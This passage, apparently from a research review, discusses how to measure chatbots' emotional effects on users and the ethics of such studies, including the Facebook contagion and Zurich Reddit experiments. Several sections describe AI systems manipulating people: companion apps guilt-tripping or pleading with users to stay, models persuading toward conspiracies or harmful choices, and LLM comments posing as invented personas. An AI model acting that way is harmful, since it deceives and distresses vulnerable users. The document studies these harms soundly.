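*A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* demonstrated the effect with real data. It took pairs of well-measured tasks and repeatedly used only part of the data, which made the measures less reliable. The correlations between the tasks tended to shrink as a result.

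Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation, but noise often explains only part of the gap. *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs* did this for two measures of performance on the same attention tasks. Correcting for their reliability raised the correlation only from about 0.3 to about 0.5. The formula also requires the errors in the two measures to be unrelated, so it can't correct for a shared bias such as politeness.

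A measure with low reliability can still be useful for comparing replies. If an alarming reply raises everyone's heart rate by about 5 beats per minute, heart rate will clearly distinguish it from a calm reply. But the rise will hardly distinguish one person from another, because everyone reacts alike. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* describes the same problem with laboratory tasks, which psychologists often design to have a strong effect on everybody.

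The same paper suggests that measures can disagree because they cover different periods. A laboratory task captures a few minutes of behaviour, while a questionnaire may cover weeks. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of people who use role-play companions, asked participants to report their mood frequently by choosing emoji and to complete a depression questionnaire, the PHQ-8, on days 0, 7 and 14. The PHQ-8 normally asks about the past two weeks, so a score on day 7 would partly describe the week before the study and could differ from the mood reports even if both were accurate.

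It is also possible that the parts of an emotion are only loosely connected. On what Mauss and colleagues call the latent view, a charging bear triggers fear, which then produces the feeling, the pounding heart and the urge to run. On the emergent view, no central mechanism coordinates these responses. Each has its own causes, and people call the combination "fear".

Feelings agree better with behaviour than with bodily signals, although noisier bodily measures could account for some of that. Agreement also depends on what people are trying to do. In two experiments that the review cites, it fell when people tried to suppress their reactions to emotional pictures. These findings contradict a simple version of the latent view, which predicts that all the responses should agree about equally well in every situation. The review concludes that both views, once suitably qualified, predict some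 coherence but not much. Finding some coherence therefore doesn't prove that a central mechanism exists, since events in the world can also make several responses occur together.

The cause of a disagreement affects what researchers should do about it. They can reduce noise with longer recordings or more questions, and fix a timing mismatch by making both measures cover the same period. But if the parts of an emotion really do change differently, better instruments won't remove the disagreement, and combining the measures into one score would hide it. For example, a reply that lowered distress by 0.3 standard deviations and raised arousal by 0.3 would show no change on an "upset" score that weighted the two equally.

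### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The standard test of whether measures capture their targets is a table of correlations called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. To separate them, researchers need to measure at least two traits in at least two ways. Here is an invented matrix for how people feel after a chat, with reliabilities in brackets:

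| | Self-rated sadness | Self-rated tension | Coded sadness | Coded tension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated sadness | (0.85) | | | |
| Self-rated tension | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
| Coded sadness | 0.40 | 0.20 | (0.75) | |
| Coded tension | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 | (0.70) |

Two measures of the same state should correlate substantially, as they do here for sadness (0.40) and tension (0.35). These correlations are higher than those between different states measured in different ways (0.20), as they should be. They should also be higher than the correlations between different states measured in the same way (0.60 and 0.55), but they are lower. The method therefore has a large influence on the scores, and a researcher with only the questionnaire could easily overestimate how closely sadness and tension are related. Campbell and Fiske's last criterion is that the states should be related in the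 same pattern whichever method researchers use, which takes at least three states to check properly.

Many measures failed these tests. In one of the early studies that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children had apparently formed general impressions of one another that influenced every rating.

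AI researchers have used the matrix, but apparently not yet to study how chatbots affect users' emotions. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) applied it to language models' answers to personality questionnaires. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapted it to check whether benchmarks that supposedly test the same ability rank models in the same order.

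The closest example is *EviDial* (2026), which compared five protocols for judging which of nine depression symptoms a dialogue gave enough evidence to assess. Judgments of the same symptom under different protocols correlated at 0.74 on average, compared with 0.31 for different symptoms under the same protocol. This pattern would be expected if the judgments depended more on the symptom than on the protocol, but the paper cautions that these correlations alone don't confirm construct validity. They also concern whether there was enough evidence to assess a symptom, not how a chatbot made anyone feel.

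Bodily signals can go into such a matrix too. *How Can We Size Your Core Issue?* included them among its measures of how much political issues matter to people, and found strong agreement between the measures. But it compared each person's most and least important issues, and leaving out the issues in between tends to raise correlations.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that the original matrix mixes real relationships with measurement error and has no significance tests. Their version uses several indicators of each trait to estimate correlations free of random error, then tests the criteria statistically. They demonstrated it on data from 18,047 people. Few chatbot studies could put sensors on that many participants, but a large online trial could collect ratings of several emotions and code messages for the same ones, which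 would be enough for a first matrix.

### Disagreements in studies of AI

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argue with a chatbot that took the opposite side. In two of each person's four conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. Participants didn't know this during the first half, and they rated the adaptive version 1.42 points more persuasive than the ordinary one on a seven-point scale. After the researchers told them about the sensing halfway through, that advantage shrank to 0.33 points, but how far the conversations shifted people's opinions did not clearly change.

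People may have thought less of the chatbot's arguments while still being swayed by them. But the disclosure always came at the midpoint, so tiredness or boredom could also have lowered the ratings. With 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a change in how much opinions shifted. It measured opinion rather than emotion, though the same split could occur between users' ratings of a reply and their reported mood.

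The emotions that software infers often differ from those users report. *PAIR* (2026) describes a spoken companion that estimated users' arousal from transcripts of their speech. Its estimates correlated at only 0.236 with users' own ratings, and one participant pointed out that venting wasn't the same as being angry. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), software classified neutral or serious faces as negative when users reported being relaxed and satisfied.

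The table adds disagreements from studies in earlier sections.

| Study | Measures that disagreed | Most plausible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Persuasiveness ratings fell after disclosure, but opinion shifts didn't clearly change | People can be swayed by a chatbot they rate poorly, though the order of the conversations may explain the ratings |
| *PAIR* | Arousal inferred from words barely matched self-rated arousal | A transcript loses tone of voice, which carries much of the intensity |
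| *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* | Software saw negative faces, but users reported calm satisfaction | People often look serious when they are listening |
| Shimgekar and colleagues | A ring recorded more "high stress" minutes, but stress ratings fell | The ring was still adjusting to its wearers |
| Loveys and colleagues | An emotional voice raised skin conductance, but people felt less supported | The voice was arousing without being comforting |
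| Proctor and colleagues | Heart rate variability fell in conversations that reduced loneliness | Talking takes effort, even when it is welcome |
| De Freitas and colleagues | People stayed longer after a hook but didn't expect to enjoy it more | The hook left the conversation unfinished |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm models increased sadness about parting, but not clearly the number of goodbyes | People also say goodbye out of politeness or curiosity |
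| Genç and colleagues, follow-up | Pessimistic agents made people feel worse but received slightly more money | People may give for reasons other than a good mood |
| Sharma and colleagues | Potentially disempowering conversations got more thumbs-up | Users like agreement and may not notice harm |

Several of these results conflict only if someone treats arousal, or time spent in the app, as a measure of comfort.

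The absence of a behaviour can also mislead. Liu and colleagues cite survey research in which often fewer than 10% of people used optional explanations, and many had misunderstood the question before help arrived. Similarly, a user who never asks a chatbot to stop an upsetting line of conversation may still want it to.

Measures can also agree without supporting each other. In the stress-support trial by Shimgekar and colleagues, mood improved about equally with both versions of the chatbot. Heart rates were also lower during chats, which would fit a calming effect, but only one group wore the rings that recorded them.

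Automated coding and self-report also seemed to agree in an early version of the 28-day ChatGPT trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). The coding found that people who typed to the chatbot disclosed more about themselves than those who spoke to it, and they also reported more emotional dependence. The researchers suggested that the disclosure might explain the dependence. But a later version of the paper found no significant effect of the assigned conditions, so the researchers may have used the coding to explain a difference that didn't exist. The consultations with a supposed AI doctor are a better example of agreement, because being randomly assigned to one lowered both stress ratings and cortisol compared with being assigned to a human doctor.

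### Matching the measure to the question

No measure is best for every purpose. The table suggests where to start.

| Question | Main measure | Useful addition | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a conversation upset someone at the time? | Ratings of valence and arousal just before and after | Skin conductance, to find the moment | Reading arousal as distress |
| Are users becoming attached? | Repeated questions over weeks about missing the chatbot | A choice that costs them time or money | Mistaking habit for attachment |
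| Is it harming a vulnerable minority? | Coded transcripts, with people checking both flagged and unflagged cases | Health records and interviews | Relying on the average user |
| What does one reply do? | Ratings after randomly assigned replies | A choice offered straight afterwards | Asking users what caused their mood |
| What does the whole product do? | Wellbeing after weeks of randomly assigned access or no access | Phone records of contact with other people | Ignoring people who drop out |

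Averages are particularly poor at revealing harm to a minority. Suppose an update makes 1% of users 30 points more distressed on a 100-point scale and doesn't affect anyone else. The average rises by only 0.3 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 20, reliably detecting that rise would take about 71,000 people per group, by the formula in the section on bodily signals. A trial that counted severe cases instead would need only about 2,300 people per group if the update raised the share of severely distressed users from 1% to 2%.

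### A protocol for comparing two chatbots

Suppose a company's current chatbot, version A, offers bereaved users general condolences, and a new version B asks about the person who died. The company wants to know whether to switch. Its researchers decide that a difference of 5 points on a 100-point distress scale would matter. If scores have a standard deviation of 20, they need 256 people per group to detect that difference. They expect a fifth to drop out, so they recruit 640 and randomly assign half to each version for a month.

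Participants rate their distress and arousal just before and just after the first chat, on a page separate from the chatbot. Of these participants, 160 have the first chat in a laboratory, wearing skin electrodes on their non-dominant hand. The researchers compare the skin responses with the arousal ratings. With 80 people per version, the study could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.45 or more, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that none exists.

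They leave out facial electrodes because one measure can interfere with another. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing’s detection of emotion–behavior relationships* found that face-reading software agreed less well with self-reports when people wore electrodes on their faces, possibly because the electrodes covered features the software needed.

After the ratings, both versions close with the same neutral sentence. Participants can then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes, knowing their fee is the same either way. Later, two coders label the participants' messages for expressed distress without seeing the chatbot's replies or knowing the version. They then read the full conversations for signs of serious harm. Because they could probably guess the version from these, the researchers treat the harm labels more cautiously when comparing A with B.

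A month later, participants rate their distress several times a day for three days, which gives a steadier estimate than a single rating. They also report how often they have spoken to friends and family. The researchers phone a random sample of the people who dropped out and ask them the same questions.

Before collecting any data, the researchers publish a rule for conflicting results. Without one, they could emphasise whichever measure favoured the new version. If the two versions had identical effects, five independent measures would still have a 23% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference. Other teams might reasonably choose a different rule, but this one gives priority to how people feel and to lasting effects:

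| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| B lowers distress after the first chat and is no worse after a month | Switch to B |
| B lowers distress at first but is worse after a month | Keep A |
| B raises skin conductance but not distress | Describe B as more arousing, not more upsetting |
| More people stay with B but feel no better | Don't count staying as a benefit |
| Coders find serious harm with either version | Stop using that version until clinicians have reviewed the cases, whatever the averages |
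| Anything else | Keep A and report the results as inconclusive |

Here, "no worse" means that the whole 95% confidence interval for B's distress score minus A's lies below 5 points. A non-significant difference would not be enough, because the trial could have been too small to detect a real one.

Suppose distress after the first chat is 6 points lower with B (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1 points lower). B also produces larger skin responses, and 45% of its users stay for extra time, compared with 35% of A's. The coders find no serious harm. A month later, distress is 1 point higher with B (interval 2.5 points lower to 4.5 points higher). The company can switch to B and say that it eases distress on the day. But the company has no evidence that B helps people grieve over the following month, even though more of them stayed for extra time.

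## The ethics of causing distress in order to measure it

The company in the last section hoped that both of its chatbots would comfort people, but it might come to suspect that version B makes some grieving users feel guilty. The obvious test is to give B to a random half of a group of mourners and see whether they feel worse than the rest. If the suspicion is right, the researchers will have hurt people who were already suffering. But if they don't run the trial and the company releases B anyway, it may hurt many more people without anyone measuring the harm.

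### The rules

Research ethics in the United States rests largely on the Belmont Report of 1979. A national commission wrote it after the Tuskegee scandal, in which government doctors had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Its first principle, respect for persons, means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, with extra protection for those who can't. The second, beneficence, means keeping harm low and making sure the likely benefits justify any that remains. The third, justice, means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

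Federal regulations known as the Common Rule turn these principles into procedures. A committee called an institutional review board has to approve most studies. It can require less of studies that carry only minimal risk, meaning the expected harm is no greater than in daily life or routine examinations. That standard fits chatbots poorly. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to them, so an hour with a popular one is arguably part of daily life. But if that chatbot often makes bereaved people feel guilty, the risk would count as minimal only because the harm is common.

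Researchers must normally obtain informed consent, which means telling people what will happen, what the foreseeable risks are and that they may stop at any time. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only when a study's likely value justifies it and no other method would work. The code forbids deceiving people about research that is reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. It also requires psychologists to debrief participants and explain any deception as early as they can.

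Researchers who expect B to distress mourners severely can't give it to them without warning them. But a warning that the chatbot may induce guilt would create a strong demand characteristic, because participants would look for guilt and probably find some. One compromise is to give everyone the same general warning and explain at the end which version they had. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, in which chatbots argued for or against conspiracy theories. The consent form told all participants that information in the study might not be accurate.

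A company that tests its own chatbot on its own users, with its own money, usually doesn't need ethics-board approval. The Common Rule mainly covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, although many universities apply it more widely. It also defines research as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a company can describe its test as product improvement. Privacy and consumer law still apply, as do medical rules if the chatbot counts as a medical device. Oddly, a university needs approval to give a new version to 300 volunteers who have read about the risks, while the company can release it to everyone without approval. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for people's tendency to object more to comparing two untested versions than to imposing one of them on everybody.

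### Two experiments without consent

Meyer was writing partly about Facebook, which changed what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds for one week in January 2012. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). Facebook hid some friends' posts that contained positive words from some users, and some that contained negative words from others. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, an effect of roughly d = 0.02.

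The paper argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy. Reporters soon found that the policy hadn't mentioned research until about four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock had worked on the study, said its ethics board had not needed to review the study because Facebook had collected the data. The journal's editor then published an expression of concern, acknowledging that Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule but questioning whether users had been able to consent or opt out.

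Kramer replied that the team had wanted to test the common worry that seeing friends' happy posts makes people feel worse. He conceded that the paper's benefits might not have justified the anxiety it caused. Meyer and other ethicists defended the study in *Nature*. They argued that Facebook could have made the same change to its feed permanently without asking anyone, and that condemning the researchers would encourage companies to keep such experiments secret.

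That defence is persuasive about the risk but not about the consent. The average effect was tiny, and an ordinary change to the software might have had a bigger one. But we can learn little from an average about the most vulnerable of 689,003 people. The researchers also had only word counts, which may not reflect mood, since somebody whose friends sound gloomy may write less cheerfully out of tact. Nobody asked the users how they felt, told them about the experiment afterwards or offered help to anyone who had taken it badly. Facebook could easily have notified them at the end of the week without affecting the data it had already collected.

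In the second case, University of Zurich researchers used language models to write and post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The comments ran from November 2024 to March 2025. Some were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to infer the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments.

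The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after it had ended, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. The researchers replied that asking for consent would have made the study unrealistic, that one of them had read every comment before it went up, and that society needed to know how persuasive such accounts could be. The university said its ethics committee had called the project exceptionally challenging and had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. The university formally warned the lead researcher. Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish.

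The researchers could catch abuse by reading each comment, but they couldn't remove the deception, which was the most likely cause of emotional harm. A user who had comforted an invented rape survivor might feel foolish or betrayed on learning the truth, and might be slower to comfort a real survivor. The researchers also had an alternative. As the moderators pointed out, OpenAI had tested persuasion with a copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on people who hadn't agreed to take part.

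### How much harm upsetting studies do

Psychologists have been deliberately making volunteers sad for decades. In a typical mood induction, people listen to mournful music while recalling a sad memory, or watch a distressing film. *Positive and negative mood states do not influence cross-modal auditory distraction*, a study of mood and attention, cites a meta-analysis in which such procedures typically raised the average negative rating on the PANAS by 0.45. This adds 4.5 points to the total score, equivalent to rating four or five of the ten negative words one step higher.

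The sadness also tends to fade. *Inducing sadness and anxiousness through visual media* tracked people's moods for eight minutes after films or a slideshow. The slideshow's effect was short-lived and the films' effect lasted longer, with moods recovering quickly at first and then more slowly. Eight minutes is too short to show whether anyone was still upset hours later. Researchers can speed up the recovery, though. *Research with adolescents who engage in non-suicidal self-injury* describes a study in which participants dwelt on unhappy thoughts and then watched a nature video, after which their moods were better than when they had arrived.

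The University of Oxford's *Negative mood induction in participants with or without a history of depression* (2023) sets out the conditions under which the university's researchers may induce sadness without a full ethics application. Participants get at least 24 hours to read about the procedure and are told that it aims to make them sad. A researcher stays in the room, stops at once if anyone becomes excessively distressed, and asks at the end whether the person's mood has returned to normal. The researcher can use happy music and positive statements to cheer up anyone who is still sad, though Oxford says this is hardly ever necessary. Studies that use deception, such as false feedback on a test, need a fuller review.

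Oxford's reassurance depends heavily on participants having control over their mood. According to its guidance, they have to work at becoming sad, so those who don't want to are unlikely to succeed. But a chatbot can make someone feel guilty for leaving without that person's cooperation.

The best evidence on more serious distress is *Does it hurt to ask?* (Jaffe, DiLillo and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis of studies that asked people about trauma, covering 73,959 participants in 70 samples. Some felt distressed straight away, but the distress was not extreme, and people generally found taking part positive and didn't regret it. Those with a trauma history or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) were more distressed, especially in interviews. *Participation in Trauma Research* (Griffin, Resick and colleagues) likewise found that the vast majority of 430 survivors of domestic violence,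 rape or assault tolerated the assessments very well.

A positive average can still include some bad experiences. In *Does trauma survey research cause more distress than other types*, researchers randomly assigned outpatients in a PTSD programme to answer questions about trauma or about other things, and the trauma questions left people sadder and more tense. When Eve Carlson and colleagues (2003) interviewed 233 psychiatric inpatients about trauma, 66 were very upset by the questions and 17 stopped the interview. The team regarded this as close to a worst case.

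Ethics boards can reasonably conclude from this research that asking a bereaved woman about her father's death is usually safe, but not that it is safe to let a chatbot blame her for it. In *Study* (2015), a University of Nebraska-Lincoln news release about the meta-analysis, Jaffe drew a related distinction between talking about trauma and experiencing it. Her colleague David DiLillo added that participants in well-run studies are in a safe place and can leave when they like. People in a covert experiment can't decide to leave it because they don't know they are in one.

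### What a debriefing can undo

Experiments that hurt people's feelings by deceiving them offer a closer comparison. In *Debriefed but still troubled?*, Miketta and Friese (2019) gave volunteers false feedback about their intelligence, or about how attractive and likeable they were, and then tested whether a debriefing repaired the damage. *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions* (Miketta, 2018) reports five of the six experiments in detail. In one, participants recorded a video for a supposed online dating study and were told that two strangers had rated them between 1 and 3 out of 7 for intelligence, likeability and looks. In another, they struggled with a fake intelligence test that was far too hard. The table gives their average mood scores, where higher is better.

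| | Dating study | Intelligence test |
|---|---|---|
| Not threatened | 3.93 | 4.05 |
| Threatened, not yet debriefed | 3.30 | 3.56 |
| Threatened, written debriefing | 3.50 | 3.72 |
| Threatened, spoken debriefing | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| Threatened, written debriefing and an essay about helping others | 3.60 | 3.65 |

In both experiments, the written debriefing closed about a third of the gap. Each group had only 25 to 30 people, so the differences between kinds of debriefing are mostly noise. Across four of the experiments combined, a written debriefing improved wellbeing by d = 0.22, compared with an original harm of d = 0.65. In the sixth experiment, a long personal debriefing worked best.

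The harm may be a little smaller than it looks. In the dating study, the comparison group received flattering ratings, so praise could account for part of the gap. A day or two later, the groups still differed by about d = 1.00 on a questionnaire, but this included questions about how much people had liked the study and how competent the experimenter seemed. People who were insulted in a study might dislike it without still being unhappy. Even so, Miketta and Friese found emotional after-effects lasting two weeks or more, which makes it doubtful that a debriefing returns people to where they started.

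Debriefings seem to correct beliefs better than they repair feelings. In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2022) studied people who had received misinformation that could distort their memories. A debriefing that named and described the false details eliminated the misinformation's effect. They note that standard debriefings in earlier research had generally fallen short.

Costello and colleagues used this kind of detailed correction. Participants whose chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory read that it might have invented evidence, then talked to a second chatbot that had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 after the first conversation and fell by 19.2 after the second, ending below where it had begun. But people gave the final rating straight after the correction, when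 the expected answer was obvious, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Humiliation also has no equivalent of a fact-check. The woman can learn that a chatbot was following instructions when it told her she should have visited her father more, and still wonder whether it was right.

### What AI studies do to protect people

Some safeguards apply before a study begins. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 20 South Koreans who had faced prejudice for attending less prestigious universities. They red-teamed an AI system, meaning they deliberately provoked it into harmful behaviour, so they were in effect asking it to insult them. The recruitment notice warned of offensive content, and applicants filled in a questionnaire about trauma symptoms. The researchers excluded seven who reported signs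 such as disturbed sleep or being constantly on guard, and gave them information about counselling. Participants still reported stress and negative thoughts about their group, but also a sense of agency from helping to protect others.

Other safeguards work during the conversation. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems interview 450 people about topics including obesity and ethnic identity. Participants could press a report button, which instructed the interviewer to change its line of questioning and sent a record to the researchers. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) gave people in AI-led psychiatric interviews a control for ending the chat. If the AI detected acute danger, it was supposed to stop the interview, direct the person to human or emergency help, and flag the session for human review.

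A flag helps only if someone acts on it. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that their records don't show how quickly anyone responded or whether clinical follow-up happened. A study that expects to upset people should have a counsellor on call while the chats are running, with a fixed limit on how long a flagged participant can wait. This restricts when people can take part, which is a real drawback for an online trial, but a list of phone numbers is a poor substitute for a counsellor when a participant is in crisis late at night.

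Researchers can also lower the stakes. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used imaginary dilemmas and explained the best choice in each one afterwards. Costello and colleagues had people write social media posts without publishing them, and Google DeepMind similarly limited the real harm its manipulation experiments could cause. But an imaginary quarrel hurts less than a real one, so these studies can't show how upset people would be in the situations that matter most.

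Participants should also be able to withdraw their data. A debriefing template from Erasmus University Rotterdam (2023) lets people who were misled have their answers deleted and still be paid. Deleting the answers respects their wishes, but it can bias the results in the same way as dropout.

### A stimulus nobody can read in advance

An ethics board can watch a sad film or read cruel feedback before any participant does. In a chatbot study, the board can approve the model, the instructions and the filters, but not the replies, because these don't exist until a participant writes something. When the four-week UK trial began, no one could have known what a warm model would tell a particular person in their twentieth conversation.

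Seriously harmful replies can be too rare to show up in a pilot but still reach participants in the full trial. If 1,000 people each receive ten replies a day for 28 days, the trial delivers 280,000 replies. If one reply in 10,000 is seriously harmful, participants would receive about 28 such replies. Researchers who read 3,000 replies in a pilot would have about a 74% chance of finding none.

The treatment can also differ from the one the board approved. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed four models to promote conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2 mostly refused, and argued against the theory in 62.5% of those conversations. Google also replaced Gemini 3 Pro with a newer version while the researchers were still collecting data. GPT-5.2 did less harm than its instructions called for, but a model could just as easily depart from instructions to be gentle and do more harm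 than intended.

Fixed scripts, like those behind the digital human Holly and the supposed AI doctor in earlier sections, solve the problem but give up what makes chatbots distinctive. Less drastically, researchers can have a second model check each reply before it appears and hold back doubtful ones for a person to read. They can also freeze the model version where possible, begin with a few dozen participants, and decide in advance how many serious reactions will end the trial. Drug trials also use staged recruitment and stopping rules because nobody knows beforehand how each patient will react.

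### The cost of screening

Screening protects participants but can also hide the harm researchers are looking for. *Mood effects on semantic processes* recommends particular care with people who have depression or have recently lost a close relative, because negative material can make them brood and feel much worse. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* excluded people with mental disorders from its mood inductions. By such standards, a study of how chatbots affect grief might exclude the bereaved people it needs to study.

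Imagine that a manipulative reply raises distress by 20 points in the most vulnerable 10% of users and by 1 point in everyone else. The average effect is

0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 points

A trial that screens out the vulnerable group will find an effect of 1 point, about a third of the true average, and will miss the large harm to that group. A larger trial would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

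Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose physical or mental health could make them vulnerable to distress. Among the remaining participants, those with lower self-esteem were more easily swayed towards harmful financial choices. The evidence for this link was weak (p = 0.03, among many traits tested), but if the link is real, the study probably excluded some of the most susceptible people.

Studies can also lose data from distressed people after they begin. Mohammadi and colleagues analysed only interviews with at least six responses from the participant, a sensible rule for judging interview quality. But four of the six sessions that triggered the safety stop ended too early to be included. The rule therefore made early crises less likely to be counted than later ones. The researchers caution that their safety figures don't describe everyone who registered, but anyone comparing chatbots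 for safety should report every stopped session, however short.

Under the Belmont principle of justice, it would be unfair to vulnerable people to test a product on them that others will profit from, but it would also be unfair to them to release products tested only on resilient people. Several studies have taken a middle course. The University of Oxford's procedure admits people who have been depressed in the past but not those who are depressed now. In *Dispositional self-compassion and responses to mood challenge in people at risk*, people prone to relapse into depression listened to slowed-down Prokofiev for eight minutes while rehearsing a sad memory. *Virtual Reality Mood Induction and Body Image Disturbance in Adolescents* went further and induced low moods in teenagers with eating disorders. The researchers checked for depression before each session, postponed or cancelled it if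 the score was in the severe range, and followed the sad induction with a happy one.

For chatbots already in use, researchers can often avoid adding harm by removing a distressing feature instead of introducing one. They could recruit people who already use a companion app that pleads with them to stay, and randomly give half of them a version that just says goodbye. Nobody gets a worse version than the one they already chose, and if distress falls in the group given the new version, the difference between the groups is evidence of the pleading's effect. Vulnerable users could take part with much less risk. The researchers would still have to help anyone in the group that kept the original version who became seriously distressed, and the method can't test a harmful feature before its release.

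### Testing without a human target

As far as anyone knows, a simulated user can't be hurt, and it can have the same upsetting conversation many times. Its usefulness depends on how closely its reactions match those of people. Ivey and colleagues ran one of the better tests of this. Five AI interviewers each questioned 30 people on each of three topics, and then questioned simulated people about the same topics. For each of the 15 combinations of interviewer and topic, the researchers compared the average for real people with the average for simulated people on 12 measures.

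The average correlation was 0.86, so the simulations were good at predicting things like how much relevant information an interviewer would draw out. For how comfortable people felt, the correlation was only 0.60. With 15 data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.85, so the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to very strong. The simulations also underestimated people's comfort overall.

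The transcripts suggest why comfort was harder to predict. When a question made simulated participants uncomfortable, they tended to say so, with lines like "I don't really want to get into it", and the interviewer moved on. Real people more often said nothing to the interviewer and instead used the report button or left a note afterwards, so the interviewer kept probing. A chatbot could therefore pass a simulated test by responding well to complaints that real users often don't make.

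Mohammadi and colleagues found a similar fault in simulated psychiatric patients. When a language model simply acted out a clinical case, experts judged that it disclosed too much in 11 of 30 interviews. With more detailed character profiles and rules about what to reveal, this fell to 3 of 30, so the fault is partly fixable. But looking realistic is not enough. In Ivey and colleagues' study, experts rated simulated participants as slightly more realistic than real ones, yet participants' comfort was still among the hardest things to predict.

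Another approach is to leave the user's reaction out of the score. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, instructed models to persuade a simulated user on 600 topics, ranging from whether cake is better than pie to whether the user should abduct someone. The simulated user was there only to keep the conversation going. A separate model judged whether each message attempted to persuade, regardless of whether the user gave in. The researchers chose this design partly because testing the worst topics on people would be unethical, and partly because they don't trust language models to imitate how people change their minds.

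The same method would work for emotional harm. Researchers could ask a model to make a simulated user feel guilty for logging off and count how often it tries. This process measure wouldn't show how much the attempts upset people, but it is enough for some decisions. For example, a company can stop a companion app from threatening self-harm without knowing how badly the threats upset users. Researchers can use simulations to find and remove the worst behaviour first, and ask people to take part only when they still need to learn how people feel.

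### The intrusion of measurement

Measuring feelings can wrong people even when nothing upsets them. A woman who agrees to wear a ring for a stress study may not realise that its heart and sleep data could also reveal an illness or a pregnancy. People who agree to be recorded also haven't necessarily agreed to how the recording is used. In the virtual-reality study by Wei and colleagues, participants learned only halfway through that the chatbot had been adapting to their bodily signals. Researchers may need to hide such a feature for a while to test its effect, but they can ask beforehand for permission to use the data in ways they will explain later.

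Transcripts raise a similar problem, because they often contain other people's secrets as well as the user's. Ivey and colleagues kept their participants' transcripts private, as did Mohammadi and colleagues. Costello and colleagues put all the conversations from their first experiment online. Publishing them lets other researchers check the coding, but it is easier to justify for conversations about the moon landing than for those about a parent's death.

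The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning data about their physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This includes software that infers fear from a face or voice, but not a sensor that only records a heartbeat, unless an AI system then infers an emotion from it. Since February 2025, the act has banned these systems in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer may not, for example, use software to monitor call-centre staff for signs of irritation.

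The EU AI Act's definition of emotion recognition depends on the kind of data used. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, inferring emotions from the rhythm of someone's typing counts as emotion recognition, but inferring them from what the person writes doesn't, because the content of a text isn't biometric data. A chatbot company that analysed millions of private messages for despair would therefore fall outside the definition, while a small wristband study might fall inside it, even though most people would surely consider the messages more intimate. The act's ban doesn't cover the messages, though data protection law still does.

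The act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university that builds its own program to estimate students' stress from skin conductance can probably rely on this exemption, even in a classroom. It is less likely to cover a commercial emotion detector bought for a study, since its maker didn't develop it only for science. Before selling a system, companies may also develop and test it without meeting most of the act's requirements, but this does not extend to tests in real-world conditions.

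Outside workplaces and education, emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Its proposal left the definition of emotion recognition and the ban unchanged. The act also requires those who use such a system to tell the people exposed to it. A researcher whose study isn't exempt would therefore have to tell the bereaved woman that software was reading her face, and she might then hide her feelings.

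## What the measures can show about manipulation by more capable systems

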